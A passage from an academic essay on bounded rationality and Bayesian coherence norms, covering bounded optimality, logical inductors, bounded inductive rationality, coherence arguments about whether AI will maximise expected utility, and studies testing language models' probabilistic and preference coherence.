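| High barometer | 0.39 | 0.03 |

The clouds predict rain better than the barometer does, but the barometer is better at predicting downpours. Suppose a program is asked equally often whether it will rain and whether there will be a downpour, and the penalty is squared error. The best program uses the clouds for the first question and the barometer for the second, with an average penalty of 0.082. But when the sky is bright and the barometer is low, which happens on about one day in fifteen if the two indicators err independently, it gives a downpour a credence of 0.69 and rain a credence of only 0.10. These credences are incoherent, since every downpour is rain. The best program that never gives a downpour a higher credence than rain uses the clouds for both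 questions, and its average penalty is 0.112.

Much of what we call a person's credences, like the station's, consists of answers she would give if asked. This is a reply to a purist who might object that the station never holds both credences at once and that each answer results from correct conditioning on one reading. If a bookmaker could trade on both answers on the same day, he would sell the station a $1 bet on a downpour for 69 cents and buy a $1 bet on rain from it for 10 cents. The station would lose at least 59 cents. A coherent program might be best in an environment full of such bookmakers, so whether a bounded agent should be coherent depends partly on who it will meet.

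A small change in the machine can also change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser standard. A program is good enough if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine, and the same factor suffices however complex the problems become.

Bounded optimality can't justify maximising expected utility, because it already uses expected utility to rank the programs an agent could run. It applies the norm to the agent's designer instead of the agent, and the designer needs to assign probabilities to the environments the agent will meet. Finding the best program may also be harder than any problem the program will face.

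In *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (2018), Thomas Icard starts from a similar notion of rationality and asks when agents that are roughly Bayesian would meet it. He illustrates the approach with costs of thinking inspired by thermodynamics. A simple model of this type rewards an agent for putting credence on hypotheses h that fit the evidence e, and charges it for moving away from its prior P. It chooses new credences Q to maximise

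Σ Q(h) log P(e|h) − c Σ Q(h) log [Q(h)/P(h)],

where c is the price of moving. The best Q(h) is proportional to P(h) × P(e|h)^(1/c). If c is 1, this is exactly conditioning. When the woman checked the sky before leaving, conditioning on dark clouds raised her credence in rain from 0.5 to 0.73. If c is 2, she should stop at 0.62. An agent for whom thinking is expensive should move in the Bayesian direction but not so far. The result does depend on charging for thought by this particular formula.

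### What a machine could compute in principle

Bounded optimality sets a different standard for every machine. The philosopher Jennifer Carr considers this a defect in theories of this sort, and Lopez-Wild describes Carr's exchange with David Thorstad about them. Carr says such theories excuse people for limited memory but not for prejudice or wishful thinking, and she thinks only convention separates the two groups. Thorstad answers that the mind's fixed architecture separates them. That architecture includes the capacity of working memory but not the beliefs that happen to be in it. He accepts that what is rational then varies from person to person.

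Lopez-Wild proposes the same limit for every agent, that its credences must be computable by a Turing machine with unlimited time and memory. No person or computer can compute anything that such a machine can't. In an infinite world, this limit rules out some probabilities, such as those of a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number. Each ticket has probability 0 but all the tickets together have probability 1, which makes the probability *merely finitely additive*. Lopez-Wild proves that no machine can compute it when the machine receives a set of tickets as an endless stream of clues ("it includes ticket 1", "it includes ticket 2", and so on). The machine must give an estimate after finitely many clues, and if every ticket mentioned so far is in the set, the set could still include every ticket and have probability 1, or include no more tickets and have probability 0.

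The theorem also applies to Savage's agent if its states are countable, like Wakker's fractions. P6 gives every state probability zero, so the agent's probability is finitely but not countably additive, and nothing can compute it on Lopez-Wild's definition. But this result depends on how the machine receives events. A machine that handles only events of the form "one of these tickets" or "none of these tickets", each followed by a finite list, can compute the lottery by assigning probability 0 to the first kind and 1 to the second.

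With finitely many states, the computability standard excludes almost nothing. Lopez-Wild shows that it only requires each probability to be a number that some program can approximate as closely as we like. Every fraction qualifies, including the host's credence that the evening will satisfy all the demands, which has denominator 2³⁰⁰. A machine could find this credence by trying every list, but it wouldn't finish before the party. We therefore need limits on time and memory, rather than computability, to explain why she can't be expected to know the answer.

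### States the agent hasn't thought of

Agents also leave out possibilities because they never thought of them. Bradley considers Bayesian theory essentially correct for agents who are aware of every relevant option and possibility and can judge them all precisely. He denies that reason requires such awareness, so he thinks other agents need further principles.

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, gives the agent a separate set of states and consequences in each context and relates the contexts by rules. Under one rule, the probabilities of events the agent already had in mind keep their ratios. Suppose the woman with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in dry, drizzle and downpour realises that it might snow, and gives snow a credence of 0.1. Her other credences should become 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. The rule doesn't determine her credence in snow. It also allows an agent's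 credence in an event to change when he describes the event differently. Someone who thinks of "war" as a single possibility may find it likely, but when he divides it into "country 1 attacks country 2" and the reverse, he may find each so unlikely that his credence in war drops. Dietrich presents stricter rules that forbid this, but his axioms don't imply them.

Dietrich also revises Savage's P6. If the agent prefers f to g, the fine partition that Savage demanded must exist in some context she could reach, for example by taking a few rolls of a die into account, but not necessarily in her present one. States must be "refinable rather than (already) refined", he writes. Every context can have finitely many states, and her probabilities are still unique in each.

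This improves on Savage for an agent with a finite model, because she never has to hold an infinite set of states in mind. But as with Savage's coin, each new roll adds events that only a further roll can split finely enough. The axiom therefore requires infinitely many contexts, and the world behind them must have infinitely many states. It fails if the universe has only N configurations, or if the agent has a fixed memory and so can be in only finitely many states of awareness.

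### Heuristics without a Bayesian standard

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues doubt that bounded agents should be measured against Bayesian norms. They study simple rules such as *take-the-best*, which can be used to judge which of two cities is larger. A person using it checks clues, such as whether a city is a capital or has a top football team, in order of reliability and stops at the first one that favours either city. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the rule on twenty problems in 1999. On new cases it was right 71% of the time, against 68% for multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs every clue. It used 2.4 clues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression. Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig later looked for evidence that incoherence harms people's finances or health and found little. They consider a rule rational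 if it works well in the environment where people use it.

One reply is that regression isn't the Bayesian ideal. It fitted the old cases better than take-the-best, 77% to 75%, but did worse on the new ones because it had fitted chance patterns in the old data. A Bayesian with sensible priors would guard against that. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved in 2018 that take-the-best is the limit of a family of Bayesian methods as the prior becomes infinitely strong, with regression at the other end. In their simulations, methods in between did better than either. But that comparison leaves out the time and effort of thinking, and saving these is one of the reasons for using a heuristic.

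Another reply is that "works well in its environment" means having a high average accuracy, with each problem weighted by how often it arises. That average is again an expected utility, applied to rules instead of acts. Gigerenzer can answer that in many situations nobody knows the weights, so people must rely on a rule's track record. The reply therefore works for cities and football teams, where researchers can count the cases, but is weaker for one-off decisions.

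### Does "ought" imply "can"?

Thorstad and Lopez-Wild hold that an agent ought to do something only if it can. If they are right, there is a short argument against the Bayesian norms: bounded agents can't be coherent, so it is false that they ought to be coherent. Carr denies that the principle applies to ideal norms.

The dogmatic host shows that the argument is incomplete. She, like anyone willing to be certain of one complete story about the world, can be coherent with almost no effort. The argument would have to be against Probabilism combined with the demand that credences reflect the agent's evidence. That combination is still worth arguing against, since nobody recommends achieving coherence by being dogmatic.

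"Can" is also ambiguous, because someone may be able to correct any one fault without being able to avoid them all. An author can correct any misprint she finds, but she can't ensure that a long book contains none. It is reasonable to say that she ought to correct a misprint when a reader points it out, though it would be harsh to say that she ought to have produced a perfect book. Similarly, the principle leaves the racegoer with a duty to change one of his four comparisons once he has seen the table, since changing one is easy.

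Carr's ideal "ought" works more like the assessment of a chess move. A move can be a mistake because it allows a forced loss, even if no human player could have seen why, and we don't blame the player for it. On this reading, no result about computation refutes the Bayesian norms. But they give little guidance in hard cases, because an agent that can't find the coherent answer can't deliberately follow them.

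Whether an agent is to blame for an incoherent credence depends on what she has had a chance to work out. If the host samples a thousand guest lists and none satisfies her family's demands, nobody would blame her for giving zero credence to the demands being met. But if a guest then hands her a list that satisfies them, she has to raise that credence, because she thinks every list has some chance of being the actual guest list.

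## Artificial agents: logical inductors and language models

Nobody would blame the host for an incoherent credence before a guest showed her the list that exposed it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) turns a similar idea into an exact standard for machines. A program's credences may be incoherent, but no bettor with limited computing power should be able to make unlimited profits by betting against them.

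### A market in unproved sentences

The program assigns a probability to every sentence of mathematics, such as "the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1". Each probability is also the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. At each step of its calculation, called a "day", the program posts new prices and must buy or sell shares at those prices. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover adds to a list of proved sentences.

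A *trader* is another program, which reads the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell. It is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, given a sentence that amounts to "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents", traders could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more, and no price would balance their orders. If the orders vary continuously, a trader that switches from buying to selling does neither at some price in between.

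Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings on a given day under every way of calling sentences true or false that fits the theorem-prover's list so far, using only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the prices if these valuations never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. Suppose the program always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the theorem-prover lists the sentence. After that, each new share is a sure gain of 50 cents, so the trader's total risk is finite and its profit is unlimited.

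A program is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it. De Finetti's standard forbids any sure loss, even of 20 cents, but a logical inductor may lose any finite amount.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. On day n, their algorithm combines the first n traders from an endless list into a single firm, with limits on what each can lose. It then searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing that day, whatever turns out to be true. The permitted gain halves every day, so the firm never gains more than a dollar in total. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the firm could too, so no efficient trader can.

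### What the prices have in common with probabilities

Every price converges, because if a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices also obey the probability axioms. For example, if A and B cannot both be true but the price of "A or B" settled below the sum of the prices of A and B, a trader could buy "A or B" and sell A and B every day, making a sure profit each time.

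The more impressive results concern sentences that the theorem-prover has not yet reached. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the intuition that if the prices never came to reflect an efficiently detectable pattern, a clever trader could use that pattern to exploit them. For example, a slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 for every number it receives, even though no single proof shows this for all numbers. For each n, one of the three sentences "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" is true. As n grows, the sum of their prices on day n approaches $1, even if running the program on n would take far longer than n days. And if nobody can efficiently predict the remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

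If we divide the price of "A and B" by the price of B for every A, the resulting conditional prices are those of another logical inductor, one that has B as an extra axiom. So, in the limit, the theory supports both Probabilism and the formula used in conditioning. It doesn't cover maximising expected utility, because a logical inductor makes no decisions, not even about which sentences to evaluate next.

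It doesn't fix a single probability function either. If a sentence has neither a proof nor a disproof, its price must stay away from 0 and 1, but two logical inductors can converge to different prices. The set-up also excludes the urn commenter, because it requires a single price for buying and selling.

### Any finite number of days

These results guarantee little about the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days. We could set every price to zero on day 23, or on each of the first billion days. So no finite record of prices can show whether a machine meets the criterion. They also note that on day 17 an inductor might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, which would make the probability of A given B 1,200% if their definition did not cap it at 100%.

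There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate a deadline for every sentence and every margin, such that if the sentence has a proof, its price stays within that margin of $1 after the deadline. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so for a small enough margin, it would be outside the margin at some point after the deadline. By looking for either a proof or such a price, the program could find out whether any given sentence of arithmetic is provable, which no program can do.

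The inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues construct does have a guarantee that holds on every day. The firm gains at most $1, and whichever trader is left out, the others together lose it at most $2. Given the weights in the construction, trader number k on the list, with a loss limit of b dollars, can therefore never be more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars ahead. For trader number 20 with a limit of $1, this is about $6.3 million. If incoherent prices earn that trader a cent a day, the guarantee allows more than 600 million such days.

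*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the related complaint that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A machine with fixed memory couldn't run it forever, because each day adds another trader and lengthens the price history.

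### Hypotheses that bid for control

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, start from choices instead of prices. Their agent faces one decision after another. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1, without finding out what the other options would have paid. It also has a list of *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

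- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 0.4 and a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. Suppose also that one hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, its tests of this hypothesis pay 0.5 on average, so it can't keep rejecting it. Its estimates must therefore rise to at least 0.49, and by the first condition, so must its average reward. The same argument applies to any promise below 0.5, so the average reward must approach 0.5, which requires taking the digit nearly every time.

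Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if one option in each decision has an expected reward that the agent can efficiently compute, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least as high. This comes close to a defence of maximising expected utility for agents with limited computing power. However, the proof assumes that rewards are numbers, and both conditions concern totals and averages. The cautious man, who judges acts by their worst consequence, would reject those conditions as premises.

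The theory also handles decisions in which the rewards depend on the agent's own program. These matter for machines because others may be able to read their code. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program takes the first option and 0 if it takes the second. An agent that knew the value of both options would know which one it would take, and would then prefer the other. So no logically omniscient agent can maximise expected utility here, but Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to take the guaranteed 0.5.

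They build their agent around an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids either the reward it promises or its balance, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance. In one of their examples, the hypothesis in place i on the list gets 1/(n × i²) in round n.

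The agent's total overestimate can never exceed the allowances paid so far, and this guarantee holds in every round, not only in the limit. But an agent that always estimated 0 would satisfy it too. It is harder to guarantee that the agent will notice good advice in time. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends an option that always pays 0.5, the tenth recommends one that always pays 0.6, both promise exactly what they deliver, and the rest promise nothing. If the first hypothesis wins the opening round, when all balances are zero, the tenth can't outbid it until its own allowances exceed 0.5. Larger allowances shorten the wait but weaken the other guarantee:

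| Allowance in round n | Limit on the average overestimate after 1,000 rounds | Rounds until the agent takes the better option |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(n × i²) | 0.012 | about 3 × 10²¹ |
| 1/(√n × i²) | 0.10 | about 660 |

Both rows satisfy the theory. In the first row, an agent making a million decisions a second would take the worse option for about 90 million years.

The agent also needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for it, and the agent would never test that option. Oesterheld and colleagues compare their approach with bounded optimality, which requires the best program a given machine can run. Their agents are easier to design but need only behave sensibly in the limit. These agents also don't have to hold coherent probabilities, and it is an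 open question whether a stronger version of the theory would require them to.

### Will exploitation make machines coherent?

Nobody has to build a machine to either of these standards. But some writers on AI expect advanced machines to maximise expected utility. They argue that a machine that didn't could accept a series of trades that is sure to lose it something valuable. Riley Harris traces this argument to Steve Omohundro in 2008.

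The argument that artificial agents will come to maximise expected utility is strongest when it combines several results with a claim about selection. An agent with circular preferences loses to a money pump, and one whose prices aren't additive loses to a Dutch book. By Wald's theorem, if the utilities are given and the agent may randomise, any rule that isn't best for any prior is worse than some other rule in every state. Developers will drop systems that waste resources, and competitors will overtake the firms that keep them. A system that can revise itself also has a reason to stop the waste, whatever its goals are. Removing all these faults seems to leave only maximisers of expected utility.

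In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies if we can't represent them as maximising expected utility. Savage's theorem doesn't show this, because it doesn't imply that violating the axioms leaves an agent worse off.

Completeness is the main gap. Commenting on LessWrong as EJT, Thornley says that no theorem implies that agents need complete preferences to avoid dominated strategies. A household robot might prefer cleaning the kitchen for $1 to cleaning it for nothing, but have no preference between weeding the garden and either of these. If it is about to clean the kitchen for $1 and someone offers it the garden instead, it may accept, since it doesn't prefer the kitchen. If someone then offers it the kitchen for nothing, it may accept again and so lose a dollar.

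Thornley's remedy is a rule against choosing any option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. The robot may still swap the kitchen for the garden, but it then refuses the unpaid kitchen. It avoids the loss without deciding how the garden compares with the kitchen.

Defenders of the argument reply that the theorems are real and that Wald's, at least, is about domination. But Wald's theorem starts from a table with a utility for every act in every state. The robot has no such table, because no utility for the garden would represent the robot's attitudes. If the garden were exactly as good as the unpaid kitchen, it would be worse than the kitchen with $1.

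Another reply is that a robot that follows Thornley's rule will look more and more like an agent with complete preferences. After giving up the paid kitchen, it always keeps the garden when offered the unpaid kitchen, as if it preferred the garden. This is true within a single series of trades, but on another day the robot may start with the garden and accept the unpaid kitchen. The rule also requires memory. A system that forgets everything between conversations can make the first swap in one conversation and the second in the next, and so lose the dollar. A bounded agent may therefore need complete preferences more than an unbounded one does.

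Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that are *corrigible*, meaning roughly that they let people correct them or switch them off. This plan would fail if exploitation forced every capable system to complete its preferences.

The philosopher Adam Bales attacks the argument more broadly in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2025). According to Harris, Bales thinks the argument needs three false claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise it. The robot is a counterexample to the second claim. The weather station, whose best program was incoherent, is a counterexample to the first if being exploitable counts as failing to avoid exploitation.

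The AI researcher Rohin Shah's objection applies to the third claim. Any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can depend on the whole history of the world. A robot that only twitches maximises its utility perfectly if that utility is 1 for histories that contain exactly those twitches and 0 for all others. To predict anything, we have to assume the utilities concern something simpler, such as money or finished tasks, and the theorems don't supply that assumption.

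Grace (2021) argues against Shah's scepticism in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, but she claims only a force. This seems the most defensible version of the claim. A system that keeps losing what it wants has a reason to change, and its owners have a reason to change it. The force is stronger the more often others exploit the system and the easier its inconsistencies are to fix. It will be weak where an inconsistency is as hard to find as the host's guest list.

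Training pressure of this kind supports a prediction about machines, not a norm. If training produced expected-utility maximisers, it wouldn't follow that the cautious man is irrational. Training might also produce machines that violate the Bayesian norms even if those norms bind every agent. Because training rewards what developers measure, a system that has faced thousands of bookmakers in training may have coherent prices for the bets they offered but incoherent credences about everything else.

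### Testing language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are convenient for testing the prediction because researchers can ask the same model thousands of questions and start afresh each time.

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked models for the probabilities of related events. They combined the answers into sums that equal zero for every probability function, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). The answers were often incoherent, with systematic errors like those people make.

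In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues measured incoherence by the profit a trader could make from it. Forecasters with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. This makes consistency a useful early sign of accuracy, though it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate.

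In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested updating by having language models recommend flights to simulated travellers over several rounds. Each choice was evidence of the traveller's preferences. A Bayesian program that conditioned on these choices kept improving, but the language models improved little after the first round. Further training on the Bayesian program's guesses made them better at this task and at others they hadn't practised. So developers can train a model to update in a more Bayesian way, but training on ordinary text had not been enough for these models. Developers have since released much more capable models, so all three results describe earlier ones.

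*Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between pairs of described outcomes, then tested how well a utility function could fit their choices. It reports that more capable models have more coherent preferences. Unlike the coherence of Shah's twitching robot, this coherence isn't trivial. A set of 500 outcomes makes 124,750 pairs, but a utility function has only 500 numbers to fit them with, so most patterns of choices would fit badly.

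But an agent can rank outcomes well without maximising expected utility. The cautious man does, and he differs from an expected-utility maximiser only when there is risk. *Utility Engineering* therefore also examines whether models' utilities have the *expected utility property*. If two outcomes have utilities of 0 and 10, a 50/50 gamble between them should have a utility of 5, whereas the cautious man would value it at 0.

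Some of the gambles have stated chances, which Anscombe and Aumann assumed, but others don't. For example, the researchers compared a model's utility for a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 with its utilities for individual candidates winning. This comparison depends on the model's own credences, but it doesn't directly test whether they are additive. To test that, a researcher would have to offer the model the same prize on different events, as Savage's method requires, and check the resulting ranking. A model could pass every test with stated chances and still choose as the urn commenter does.

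The wording of a question can also make a model's preferences look more coherent than they are. If a model has to answer "A" or "B", it will appear to have complete preferences whether or not it does, and completeness is the axiom that Thornley questions. If it always picks the option listed first, and researchers average over both orders, it will appear to be exactly indifferent. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that leading models' answers to survey questions changed a great deal with the format of the question. A model's answers about what it would choose may also differ from what it does when it can act.

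If a model passed better versions of all these tests, the fitted probabilities and utilities would summarize its choices compactly and help to predict its choices in similar situations. Other summaries would also be possible, because the objection that an agent may merely act *as if* it had certain beliefs applies to machines too. With a machine, though, researchers have the advantage of being able to look inside for quantities that correspond to one summary and not to another.

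A close fit also wouldn't make the model safe from exploitation. The fit is an average over many choices, but a money pump needs only one cycle. A set of 500 outcomes contains 20,708,500 groups of three. If the model's preferences are cyclic in one group in a thousand, there are about 20,700 cycles. Someone who can question the model without limit can look for one before offering it a trade.
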